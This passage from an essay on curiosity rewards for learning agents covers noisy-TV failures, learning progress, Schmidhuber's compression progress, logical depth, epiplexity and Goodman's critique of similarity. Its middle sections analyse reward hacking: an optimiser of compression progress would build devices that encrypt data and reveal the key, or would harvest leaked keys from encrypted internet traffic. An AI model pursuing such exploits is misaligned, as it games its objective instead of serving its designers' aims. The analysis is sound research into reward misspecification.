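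For the lamp, the outcome is always 1. If the first prediction is 0.5, the error starts at 0.5 and shrinks toward zero, so the rewards can never add up to more than 0.5. For the coin, if the current prediction is m, the average error before a step is

½ · m + ½ · (1 − m) = 0.5

whatever m is. The average reward is therefore 0.05 for every flip, forever, although the model learns nothing. After ten flips, the coin has earned on average as much as the lamp ever can. Shrinking the training steps over time would make this reward fade.

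*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) addresses this with a second network that learns how much error usually remains after training on each kind of transition. The reward is the current error minus the error expected to remain. In a grid world where some transitions were random, this reward produced a more accurate model than rewards based on plain prediction error or visit counts.

Learning Progress Monitoring, a method that Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, introduced, compares two versions of the model on a new observation. One is the current model. The other is the version before the latest update, whose error a second network estimates:

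reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

If an update halves the squared error, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the initial error. On static, both versions of the model predict equally badly, so the reward averages about zero. The current model hasn't trained on the new observation yet, so fitting that observation's noise can't increase the reward.

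Hou and colleagues tested this on MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and measured the share of cells each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action freezes the car and shows the agent random numbers.

| Reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
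| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent affects | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Prediction error minus noise (Mavor-Parker and colleagues) | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Learning progress lost the least when noise was added, but four of the six other methods in the full comparison outperformed it without noise. Its lead over disagreement with noise is too small to mean much, because its result varied by about 15 points over five runs. The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues did much worse here than in their own grid worlds, perhaps because the task was different or because a competing group ran it.

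The results were clearer in a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. Agents rewarded for learning progress reached 1,434 of them when one wall showed static and 1,340 when standing idle brought up random photographs, more than with any other method in both cases. They also had the highest score in four of six Atari comparisons.

Hou and colleagues prove, assuming simple Gaussian noise, that their reward is at least proportional to the information gained about the model's parameters. This is weaker than their claim that the reward rises and falls with that information, because the reward could still be large when the gain is small.

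Progress in prediction can also be a poor sign of learning. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, note that a model's error sometimes stays flat for a long time before suddenly improving, or rises briefly before it falls. A reward for falling error is then zero or negative while the model is still learning. They instead use the direction in which each observation would change the model's parameters, and reward observations that act on parameters already changing in a consistent direction. Noise pushes the parameters in inconsistent directions, so its effects mostly cancel out.

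The experiment used four image-labelling tasks in which 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% of the label information was pure noise. Prediction error concentrated training on the noisiest task, while the proposed method divided training almost evenly. This avoids favoring the noisiest task, but still spends about as much time on it as on the task without noise.

Some models learn from examples in their input without changing their parameters. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) shows that one can't, in general, compute learning progress from such a model's prediction errors, because that would require retesting the model on a transition it has already seen.

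### An alarm that may never ring

None of these experiments separates what a reward favours from what training finds. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, isolate the first by working out which policies maximize each reward exactly.

The main example is a machine whose alarm either rings once, at a time the agent doesn't know in advance, or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects, a display shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then goes blank. If it plays, the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and random colours. The agent already knows the rule that produces these, so it learns nothing from them. In both modes, the agent can observe whether the alarm is ringing.

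To compare two policies, Viteri and colleagues ask whether someone with the records of one could produce convincing records of the other in every possible world. An agent that inspected can produce convincing records of playing by copying the alarm readings and generating the digits and colours itself. The reverse is impossible because, however long the alarm has been silent, the record so far is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never ring. Any rule for guessing the inspection's answer must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds. If a policy inspects with probability s, its worst-case error is (1 − s)/2.

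A count bonus leads to the wrong choice. After inspecting, an agent sees almost nothing but the label 0, so its total bonus over H steps is at most 2√H + 2. Pressing one of the play buttons at every step gives at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4. At 64 steps these bounds are 18 and 18.3, and the gap widens after that, so every optimal policy skips the inspection when there are 64 steps or more. With unlimited time, every policy has an infinite total bonus and an average of zero per step, so the bonus no longer favours either choice.

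Rewarding prediction error does no better. The first observation earns 2 bits on average in either mode, because inspecting shows an unknown answer with a random colour and playing shows one of four random labels. After that, each display reading earns 1 bit in play mode and nothing after an inspection. The alarm readings also favour playing, since an agent that skipped the inspection remains less certain about them. Viteri and colleagues prove that every optimal policy plays, for any discount γ below 1 (the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay), whether the reward uses −log p or −p.

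Empowerment, which rewards the agent for how much its actions can influence what it later observes, also fails. The buttons control the digit on an active display, which is worth 1 bit per reading, but control nothing on a blank one.

Information gain is the expected drop in uncertainty about which world the agent is in. An agent rewarded for it does best by inspecting whenever the discount factor is below 1. Without discounting, every policy earns the same total of 2 bits, because an agent that plays either hears the alarm eventually or becomes nearly certain that it never will.

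Other rewards for changing one's beliefs can fail in a different way, by giving more reward for learning less. Suppose an agent can learn either four unknown bits at once, or three of them one at a time and never the fourth. A reward equal to the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities is 1.875 for learning all four bits and 3 for learning only three, because it adds up the changes at each step.

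### State entropy and DIAYN

For rewards based on states, Viteri and colleagues built separate small worlds, each with a hidden bit that one action reveals. The world for state entropy has a starting state and two final states. The action "test" leads to the final state that matches the bit, and "random" leads to either with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the distribution of visited states, averaged over possible runs with earlier steps weighted more, has an entropy of 0.47 bits for "test" and 1.37 bits for "random". Every optimal policy therefore chooses "random" and learns nothing about the bit. In any single run, the agent stays in one final state forever, so the variety exists only across runs.

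Their world for DIAYN, the skill-discovery method, has five states and two skills. One action reads the bit, and two others lead to labelled states. To get the best score, it must always be possible to tell from the state which skill the agent is using. If both skills read the bit, they could end up in the same state, so at most one can read it. An optimal set of skills therefore reads the bit in at most half of all runs, and sets that never read it score just as high.

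The table also includes a reward for the entropy of actions and next states. In the example for this reward, the agent can read the bit or move to one of two random states, and the optimum makes the three results equally likely.

| Reward | Example | Chance that an optimal policy learns the hidden fact at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, 64 steps or more | Alarm | 0 |
| Prediction error, discounted | Alarm | 0 |
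| Empowerment, discounted | Alarm | 0 |
| Information gain, discounted | Alarm | 100% |
| State entropy | Three states | 0 |
| Entropy of actions and next states | Five states | 33% |
| DIAYN | Five states | 0 to 50% |

These theorems are about perfect optimization in worlds that Viteri and colleagues designed to expose the failures, not about what training finds. A real learning algorithm may stop far from the optimum, and it usually restarts many times, so its training data can contain the fact even if its final policy never looks it up. The percentages come from different worlds, so they can't be used to rank the rewards.

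### A score that favours every real improvement

If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a positive probability, undiscounted information gain always rises when a policy's records become strictly more useful. This guarantee does not cover the alarm, because it could ring after any number of steps, which makes the number of possible worlds infinite.

To cover such cases, Viteri and colleagues construct a score directly from their comparison. They list finite experiments T₁, T₂, … that an agent could run from the start, chosen so that the list comes arbitrarily close to every such experiment. For a policy π, let ℓⱼ(π) be the worst-case error that remains in reproducing Tⱼ from the policy's records, however long it collects them. The score is

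J(π) = 1 − Σ wⱼ ℓⱼ(π)

with positive weights wⱼ that add up to 1. Any strict improvement in the records lowers at least one error and raises none, so it always raises the score. In the alarm world, the policies with the highest score are exactly those that inspect. A random display can't raise the score, because anyone who knows its rule can already reproduce it.

No algorithm can compute such a score for every policy. Suppose a policy runs a computer program and reads a hidden bit only if that program eventually stops. The policy's score then depends on whether the program stops, which no algorithm can decide in general. Delay doesn't affect the score, so reading the bit after a million steps counts as much as reading it at once. If an agent can read only one of two hidden bits, which one matters more depends on the weights.

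Viteri and colleagues also tested simplified, computable versions of the score on 22 sets of four or eight small worlds. They chose policies for three steps of interaction and measured the worst error in reproducing any of 32,768 four-step experiments. The version that minimizes average error beat the Brier reward, a close relative of information gain, in 18 of the 22 sets and lost in two, but they designed this analysis after looking at the cases. In an earlier benchmark with ten sets of worlds and a success criterion fixed in advance, another version of the score tied with the Brier reward in five sets and lost in the other five.

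## Rewarding learnable novelty, and the encrypted-stream objection

Learning Progress Monitoring, one of the rewards in the previous section, compares an agent's model before and after an update on one new observation. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008) makes this comparison on everything the agent has observed. He argues that data are interesting while an observer is learning to compress them better, and that this explains essential features of science, art and humour.

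### Compression progress

To compress a history of observations, an agent stores a model that predicts them and a record of whatever the model gets wrong. Let C(p, h) be the total number of bits this takes for a model p and a history h. Newton's law of gravity, for example, adds a short formula to the model and removes a great deal from the record of falling apples. When the agent improves its model, its reward is the number of bits saved, which is the compression progress:

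reward = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) adds that one must test both models on the same history, including the newest observation.

Each observation adds to the total at the price set by the current model, and each reward is a later reduction of that total. If we ignore the length of the first model, the rewards over a lifetime therefore add up to

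total reward = bits the observations took on arrival − bits the whole history takes at the end

Predictable data take few bits on arrival, so there is little to save. Noise takes many bits on arrival, but the final model saves almost none of them. We can check this with the lamp and the coin from the previous section, using the same counting model and ignoring the model's own length, which hardly changes. A thousand presses of the lamp switch took 10 bits on arrival, and the final model can store them in 1.4 bits, for a total reward of about 8.5 bits. A thousand coin flips took 1,004 bits on arrival and take about 999 at the end, so the agent earns about 5 bits for learning that the coin is fair. Both totals grow only with the logarithm of the number of trials, so the average reward per trial goes to zero.

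Schmidhuber's examples of boring data are a dark room and a screen of white noise. He also describes a world where every red box holds a new, easily learned pattern and every blue box holds noise. An agent rewarded for compression progress soon learns to open the red boxes, including ones it has never seen.

### Science, songs and jokes

In this theory, a thing is beautiful to an observer if the observer can describe it in few bits, and interesting while that number is falling. A song we have just heard ten times in a row is too predictable to be interesting, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality seems too arbitrary. The best choice is a song with a new regularity that the listener can pick up quickly, so it varies from listener to listener. Schmidhuber suggests that people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to enjoy Schönberg more because they can find the structure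 in his music.

Scientists and artists both look for data with unnoticed regularities. Scientists write the regularities down, while someone looking at a painting may only feel that things fit together. A joke combines familiar ideas so that describing them together takes fewer bits than describing them separately. Schmidhuber also mentions seeing himself grin in the mirror whenever he made progress at juggling.

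The evidence for all this is thin. The 2008 paper proposes experiments on whether people's enjoyment peaks when their predictions improve fastest, but it doesn't report any. It does cite a 2005 study in which a related measure, the change in an observer's beliefs, explained some patterns of visual attention better than certain earlier approaches. The theory is also hard to refute, because it sets aside pleasure from other sources, such as the memory of a first kiss that a song brings back. If people still love a song they know by heart, a defender of the theory can always attribute that to those other sources.

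### The device that reveals its key

In 2009 Schmidhuber presented the idea at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to an attendee's report in Discover, his talk was titled "Compression Progress: The Algorithmic Principle Behind Curiosity, Creativity, Art, Science, Music, Humor". According to *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, he proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI. In his papers he claims less, treating it as a curiosity reward that an agent pursues alongside other goals, on the assumption that understanding the past helps with later tasks.

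Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected during the questions. He recalled the exchange in a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. He said that science does help an agent compress what it observes, but a device that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key would score much higher.

Suppose the device picks a random 256-bit key, encrypts a billion zeros with it and shows the agent the result. The stream looks random, and the agent needs a billion bits to store it. Then the device shows the key. The agent can now replace the stream with the key, the number of zeros (about 30 bits) and a program for the cipher. If that program takes 10,000 bits, the reward is about 999,990,000 bits. In the next round the agent already has the program, so a new stream shrinks from a billion bits to about 290.

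Repeating this takes almost no computation. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second, or 3 × 10¹⁴ bits in all. An ordinary processor can encrypt a gigabyte per second, so it could produce that much data in under eleven hours. An agent that could take in the data that fast would get more reward than a person could by perfectly compressing a lifetime of input.

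The formula for the total reward also shows that hardly any data source could earn more reward per bit than the device. A sensible compressor never needs much more than 1 bit to store 1 bit of raw input, because it can always store the input as it is. The total reward therefore can't much exceed the number of bits observed, and the device's reward falls short of that number by only about 290 bits per billion. Scientific data earn less because much of their content is predictable on arrival and their measurement noise never compresses.

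The stream looks random only to an agent with limited computing power. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make this precise for pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short random seed of k bits into a long output of n bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is only k bits. But they prove that the entropy is more than n − 2 − nε for an observer whose computing time can grow only as a power of the length of the data. Here ε is a tiny number that measures how well such an observer can tell the output from true randomness. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist.

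### Counting the computing time

In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) credits Steve Rayhawk with a related thought experiment. An agent stores 2n bits from a pseudorandom generator, then gets access to the n-bit seed, which lets it store the same data in about n bits. If the agent is rewarded for this compression, it can make the reward as large as it likes by increasing n, though most people would find this very uninteresting.

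Looks points out that the size of the reward depends on how the agent counts computing time. If the agent ignores computing time, it can compress the stream without seeing the key. It stores a short stretch of the stream and a program that tries every key until one reproduces that stretch, then uses that key to generate the rest. The program would run far longer than the age of the universe, but it is short, so learning the key doesn't improve the compression.

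Schmidhuber's 2010 paper also describes a scoring rule that adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time, so halving the time saves 1 bit. The table shows roughly what happens to the billion zeros under each rule, for an agent that already has the cipher program.

| How the agent counts the cost | Bits before the key | Bits after the key | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, with a decoder fast enough to use | 1,000,000,000 | 290 | 1,000,000,000 |
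| Length, with any decoder | 300 | 290 | almost 0 |
| Length plus logarithm of running time, with any decoder | 570 | 320 | 250 |

Looks calculates that under the logarithmic rule the reward is at most about log n, but this calculation omits the stretch of stream that the search program has to store. That stretch must be about as long as the key, because many keys would fit a shorter one. When it is included, the reward is about the length of the key. That is tiny compared with a billion-bit stream, but in Rayhawk's example it is about n bits, as much as an agent limited to fast decoders would earn.

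A working agent can't use a decoder that never finishes, so the first row applies in practice. The key is so valuable because the agent's computation is limited, so imposing that limit doesn't block the objection.

Ignoring computing time does answer the encrypted-stream objection, but it also removes almost all the reward for mathematical discovery. Every theorem follows from its axioms, and a program that searches through all possible proofs is short. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level without any human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, so by a measure that ignores computing time, AlphaZero learned next to nothing. It is hard to see how a rule about computing time alone could reward a proof but not a decryption key, since both save the agent a long search.

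### Other ways to exclude the device

Subtracting the length of the device's description from the agent's reward barely helps. Even if the description takes a million bits, the first stream adds a thousand times that much to the reward.

Counting only discoveries about the outside world would still reward the agent for learning the key, since the device is a physical object and its key is a fact about the world. Excluding anything the agent brought about would also exclude its drawings and experiments, and Schmidhuber wants to reward artists for making things as well as audiences for perceiving them. The agent could also look for devices that others had built. Much internet traffic is already encrypted, and every leaked key would bring a reward.

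A more promising rule is to reward a discovery only for how much it helps compress other data. Newton's law helps compress records of planets as well as apples, but an encryption key helps with only one stream. An agent could get around this rule by having thousands of devices share a key. To prevent that, engineers would have to fix the test data in advance, and their choice would determine which discoveries are rewarded.

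Looks proposes something close to this, "weighted compression progress", which gives pseudorandom sequences zero weight and things like books and pictures of faces positive weights. He calls it less elegant than the original but perhaps more practical. It also gives up the main attraction of compression progress, which was that nobody had to list what is worth knowing.

*Unforeseen maximum* warns that penalizing one bad optimum often leaves a similar one as the next best option, as with the shared key. It also suggests why Schmidhuber missed the device. People tend to look for the best way to satisfy a goal among options they would like, and art and science are more appealing than a machine that encrypts data and then reveals the key.

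### Is the fault in the agent or in the value?

One reply is to accept that the device would earn the most reward but deny that this counts against valuing understanding. On this view, someone who wanted to understand the world would have no use for a machine that makes up secrets, so an agent that builds one has a reward that doesn't match its goal.

This is partly right. An agent that designs the device understands everything about it except the key, which it has to arrange not to know. If it chose the key itself, it could compress the stream from the start and would earn no reward. The device in *Unforeseen maximum* therefore generates its own random secrets.

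But the reply defends a value that nobody has turned into a formula, while Yudkowsky was objecting to the formula, which is all an optimizer maximizes. His objection succeeds as an argument against making compression progress the whole goal of a powerful AI. It matters much less for a robot that gets a small curiosity bonus on top of its other work and cannot build or find such a device.

### Logical depth

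Other measures also give low scores to both order and noise, but don't depend on what an observer knows. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed one of them, logical depth, which scores an object by the computing time needed to produce it from a nearly shortest description. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) uses a version in which the depth of a string is the shortest running time of any program that outputs it and can't be shortened by more than b bits. This limit rules out programs that simply contain a compressible answer.

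A billion zeros are shallow, because a very short program prints them quickly. Random bits are shallow too, because a program that lists them is about as short as any that produces them, and it runs quickly. The enciphered zeros are shallow whether or not anyone knows the key, because a short, fast program produces them.

In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett explains that copying an object, or padding it with zeros or random digits, hardly changes its depth. A fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one. So several of the tricks in earlier sections do little to increase depth. *On the Computational Complexity of Determining Value* (2021) adopts depth as a formal measure of an object's value.

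However, a long and pointless computation also produces depth. A hash function scrambles any input into a fixed number of bits, say 256, that look random. A program of a few thousand bits can start with a zero, apply the function over and over, each time to the previous result, and record every trillionth result until it has 4,000 of them, or about a million bits. This takes 4 × 10¹⁵ applications of the function. If repeated hashing has no shortcut, which nobody has proved, any program that takes half the time must already contain about half of the recorded results, which makes it about half a million bits longer than necessary. The output is therefore very deep, even though it looks like random noise to a reader.

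With no limit on time, the deepest strings of a given length are the outputs of short programs that run for an astronomical time, whatever those programs compute. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) measures these running times on the scale of the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that any program of n bits or fewer can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any computable function.

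Bennett also defines a category that would exclude the hashes. He calls an object wise if it is deep and makes a "large and interesting family" of other deep objects easy to compute. A table of solutions to a hard class of problems would qualify. But someone still has to judge whether the family is interesting.

Depth is also awkward to use as a score. Proving that a deep object is deep takes exponential effort, and proving that a shallow object is shallow is impossible. Antunes and colleagues also construct a sequence of strings whose depth, at suitable values of b, grows faster than any computable function, but raising each b by a single bit makes the growth computable. A ranking of objects by depth can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of b.

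### Sophistication and epiplexity

Sophistication is meant to measure only the structured part of a string. It is the length of the shortest description of a set in which the string is a typical member. For a billion zeros, the set can contain just that string, and for static it can contain every string of the same length. Both sets have very short descriptions, so both strings have low sophistication.

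*Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) notes that strings with nearly the highest possible sophistication encode which smaller programs eventually stop (the halting problem for those programs). Such a string would be useful, because one can write a program that stops only if it finds a counterexample to a given conjecture, and knowing which programs stop would settle many open questions in mathematics.

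Nobody could recognize the string, though. Finzi and colleagues explain that any formal proof system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and can't prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds it. Anyone who wanted to reward sophistication would have to use a rough estimate, and an optimizer would exploit the errors in that estimate.

Finzi and colleagues propose a version for observers with limited computing time, which they call epiplexity. Among all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within the time limit, one finds the program P that minimizes

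length of P + average number of bits needed to record the data using P

The first term is the epiplexity, and the second is the entropy that remains for this observer. The paper proves that a pseudorandom stream has an epiplexity close to a small constant. An optimizer rewarded for gains in epiplexity would therefore get reward for the cipher program at most once and almost none for each new key, so it would gain little by producing encrypted streams.

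It is less clear what data would score highest instead. They prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the proof guarantees only that it can grow as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, and it gives no example of high-scoring data. To estimate epiplexity in practice, they suggest the area between a neural network's loss curve and its final loss, where loss is the network's prediction error in bits. They admit that this separates structure from noise only heuristically. If a network trains repeatedly on a directory of random telephone numbers until it memorizes them, its loss also starts high and ends low, so the estimate would count the memorized numbers as structure.

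Even if epiplexity could be measured exactly, it would not measure relevance. Finzi and colleagues stress that it counts the structure a model extracts, whether or not that structure is useful for any particular task. Simple rules applied repeatedly to a grid of cells can produce a great deal of such structure.

### Predicting the next breakthrough

An agent can measure its compression progress only after it has done the learning. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as *expected future* compression progress, and ask whether past progress can predict it.

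They add a new object to the agent's compressed history and consider how the shortest available description of the whole shrinks as computing time increases. Each sudden drop in length is a breakthrough. A random object brings no breakthroughs, while one that contains a pattern of its own allows some local progress. They are most interested in a third case, in which the object and the history help to explain each other. A decryption key for a stream the agent has already stored is an extreme example of this, so the new definition remains open to Yudkowsky's objection.

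The main theorem concerns the time since the last breakthrough. Suppose the last drop came when the agent was considering models of m bits, and it has now tried all models shorter than t bits without another. The chance that there is still a drop to come is then about

2^(−(t − m))

up to a factor that grows as a power of the string's length. The reason is a matter of counting. When a model captures more of a string's structure, fewer bits are left over to vary, so fewer strings fit that description. Strings with structure that only a model of t bits or more reveals are rarer than strings whose structure ends at m bits, by roughly this factor. Ten more bits without a breakthrough reduce the chance about a thousandfold. The number and size of earlier drops hardly matter, though many practical methods rely mainly on the size of the latest one.

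The chance of another drop also depends on how the world generates strings. One assumption is that the string is typed at random, and another is that it is the output of a program typed at random. If the best description so far is 100 bits longer than t, another drop is about 99 times as likely under the second assumption, and the expected progress is about 2,475 times as large. Under a third assumption, which also penalizes long running times, the expected progress is almost zero.

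These results use the busy beaver scale, on which most of the running times are physically impossible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran every program up to a certain length on three simple systems, each for at most 100,000 steps:

| System | How it works | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag | Rewrites a string of letters by fixed rules | 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Updates a row of 512 cells by one rule | 34 million |
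| Brainfuck | A programming language, here with 7 instructions | 2.3 billion |

They recorded, for every output that several programs produced, how the length of the shortest program fell as they allowed more steps. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last progress, the less progress was still to come on average. The penalty for long running times made less difference than the theory predicts, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

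The tests support the rule for the outputs of very short programs. An agent that followed it would drop a subject after a long stretch without progress and keep watching a device that had just revealed a key. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect that for living things and the weather, by contrast, a long history of discoveries is a better sign of more to come, but defining a distribution of strings that favours such objects remains an open problem.

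## Which differences count, and who decides

Almost every repair so far has required somebody to choose something, such as a threshold, a table of similarities or a set of test data. Counting every possible property equally can't replace that choice, because it makes any two different things exactly as alike as any other two. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this in 1969. His result is known as the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

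### Counting all the properties

If we treat a property as the set of things that have it, then n things have 2^n possible properties, because each thing can be in or out of the set. A property that two particular things share must include both of them, while each of the other n − 2 things can be in or out. Any two things therefore share 2^(n−2) properties.

By the same count, 2^(n−2) properties include only the first thing, 2^(n−2) include only the second, and 2^(n−2) include neither. So two different things always agree on exactly half of all properties. With a duckling (D) and two swans (S and T), there are eight properties:

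| Pair | Both have | Only the first has | Only the second has | Neither has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and S | {D, S}, {D, S, T} | {D}, {D, T} | {S}, {S, T} | { }, {T} |
| D and T | {D, T}, {D, S, T} | {D}, {D, S} | {T}, {S, T} | { }, {S} |
| S and T | {S, T}, {D, S, T} | {S}, {D, S} | {T}, {D, T} | { }, {D} |

The two swans, S and T, share the property of being a swan, which corresponds to the set {S, T}. The duckling, D, and the first swan share the property of being either D or S, which corresponds to {D, S}. English has a word for the first property and none for the second, but each counts equally as a shared property.

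Suppose we build a variety measure on this by defining the distance between two items as the share of properties on which they differ. The distance is 0 for duplicates and 1/2 for any other pair. Four nearly black squares then score the same as four evenly spaced shades, and a set of static frames scores the same as a set of photographs. The measure can detect only whether two items are identical, which is how AddCarbon got a nearly perfect score by adding one atom to known molecules.

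Equal weights make every pair of things equally similar, but if we can choose the weights freely, we can rank the pairs in any order. If the similarity of two things is the total weight of the properties they share, we can reproduce any table of non-negative similarities between different things. We give the property {i, j}, which only i and j have, a weight equal to the similarity we want between them, and give every other property a weight of zero.

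### Goodman's suitcases

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same count in his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970; French translation, *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020). He argued that two things are alike only in some respect. Calling them alike without naming the respect is like saying that a chair is on the left without saying what it is left of.

If we count only the important properties, the result depends on the situation, because different properties matter in different situations. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and colour, but the pilot cares about weight and the owner about destination and ownership. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquids and a third holds a bright red one. The first two look most alike, but the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third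 water with vegetable dye. When Goodman is thirsty, the similarity between the first and third matters more, because he can drink both.

Even a quality that seems to have one natural order can have several. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D next to it than to the C an octave higher, but many musicians would say it is more like the higher C.

Goodman also has an example with three discs that shows a limit of the measures in earlier sections. One disc is half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Every two discs share exactly one colour, but no colour appears on all three. In a second set, the discs are red and blue, red and yellow, and red and green. Every two discs again share exactly one colour, so the pairwise similarities are the same for both sets. Any measure that uses only those similarities, including the determinant and the Vendi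 Score, must give both sets the same score, even though the second set has four colours instead of three and has red on every disc.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem depends on giving all properties equal weight, which no real observer does. Keeping only properties with short descriptions removes a great many useless ones, such as "being the duckling or the first swan", but it doesn't select the ones people care about. For example, "the number of white pixels is even" is a short description, yet it divides photographs as arbitrarily as it divides static.

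Some philosophers think that some respects of comparison are objectively more important than others. David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are natural, and that sharing them makes things objectively alike. Blue does seem closer to purple than to yellow, whatever anyone's purposes are. But Lewis's clearest examples are physical properties such as mass and charge, and it is hard to see how these could determine which pictures would make a varied set for the person who asked for them.

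Another reply is that people's weights aren't arbitrary, because evolution selected them. The philosopher David Stamos points out that someone in the jungle who doesn't generalize about tigers will probably be eaten. Evolution explains why people agree about so many similarities, but it doesn't settle cases where they want different things, as when one person asked for varied laptops and another for people of different ethnicities.

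Evidence can settle a lot once somebody has chosen a purpose. If chemists want molecules that act on different biological targets, they can test whether a similarity function predicts this, as Xie and colleagues did with 50 classes of activity. But the purpose has to come from what somebody values, so I don't think we could find a good similarity function without appealing to anyone's values, though the appeal can be quite small.

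### Variety joined with order

Philosophers have also tried to say which kind of variety is worth having. In the *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz describes a perfect world as one that combines the greatest possible variety with the greatest possible order. His *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686) puts this in terms of laws, saying that God chose the world that is simplest in its hypotheses and richest in its phenomena.

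Leibniz argues for both variety and order. In the *Theodicy* (1710), he argues that more of the same adds little, asking whether it would be reasonable to own a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil or to eat nothing but partridges. In the *Discourse on Metaphysics*, he points out that if someone scatters dots on paper at random, a mathematician can always find a curve that passes through all of them. Since everything follows some rule, order has to mean following a simple one.

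A frame of static is much like Leibniz's scattered dots. A rule can describe it, but the rule is about as long as the picture. A set of such frames therefore has enormous variety but almost no order, and would be a poor set on Leibniz's account.

A pseudorandom generator a few hundred characters long can produce a million different frames of static that look exactly like true noise. If order means a short rule, this set has both the order and the variety that Leibniz asked for, even though it is still static. A defender of Leibniz's formula could require an order that viewers can detect, but then the value of the set depends on who is looking. The formula also leaves open how much variety to give up for more order when we can't maximize both.

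Robert Nozick proposed a related account in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He held that a thing's intrinsic value depends on its organic unity, the degree to which it brings diverse material together into a whole. More diversity or tighter unity adds value if the other stays the same. He argued that this fits judgments people already make. Critics praise paintings for unity in diversity, scientists prize a theory that ties together many different facts, and people tend to rank animals above plants and plants above rocks.

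On Nozick's account, diversity counts only to the extent that something unifies it. Suppose diversity and unity are each scored from 0 to 1. Pure noise has a diversity of 1 and a unity of 0, so adding the scores would rate it the same as a picture with 0.5 for each. Multiplying them, which is closer to Nozick's idea, gives the noise 0 and the picture 0.25. A set of noise images would be almost worthless on this account, because nothing connects one patch of pixels with another.

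But people often value collections that have little unity. A library of a hundred excellent books on unrelated subjects is probably better than one of a hundred books on a single subject, although the second is more unified. Nozick could reply that the value lies in each book and in what readers make of them. If so, organic unity helps us judge single pictures but gives little guidance about which pictures belong in a set.

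### Yudkowsky on table legs and boredom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who raised the encrypted-stream objection, argues instead in *Complex Novelty* (2008) that an activity is new to someone only if it teaches them an insight they didn't already have. He starts from a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered his own mind to enjoy carving table legs, and has made 162,329 of them. The character learned nothing from carving the last leg that he hadn't learned from the earlier ones.

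Someone solving a first Rubik's Cube, by contrast, can learn general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A larger cube is a different puzzle, but much of what they could learn from it is already familiar. This idea resembles compression progress, but Yudkowsky calls an insight deep when it makes many later problems easier, which the key to one encrypted stream doesn't do.

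*In Praise of Boredom* (2009) adds that novelty matters only at a middle level. Nobody needs new laws of physics every day or a new way of breathing, and it would be a mistake to get bored with learning from evidence. But playing the same stage of a video game forever is boring, even if the pixels are slightly different colours each time.

Yudkowsky also argues that an AI wouldn't come to value continual novelty for its own sake, as people do, just by being rational. An agent that wanted only paperclips would explore until further searching brought too little improvement, then repeat its best method forever.

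A set of noise images fails this test because the frames differ only in their pixels. A viewer might learn from the first what static looks like, but would learn nothing from the rest. They resemble another of Yudkowsky's examples, learning that 845 times 109 is 92,105, which is new to most people but doesn't help them with anything else.

Readers objected that this might be Yudkowsky's own idea of boredom rather than humanity's. Many people are happy to succeed in the same way year after year, and some play Mario Kart thousands of times. One reader replied that ordinary lives change more than they seem to, and that people would find a truly static world unbearable. Yudkowsky accepts that other species might draw the line elsewhere. A civilization of aliens who got bored more easily than we do would seem "needlessly chaotic" to us.

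A harder objection is that learning something new may not be enough. Yudkowsky argues that insights may never run out, citing the busy beaver problem, where ever larger programs keep showing new kinds of behaviour. One reader couldn't see why solving yet another irrelevant mathematical problem was better than carving yet another table leg.

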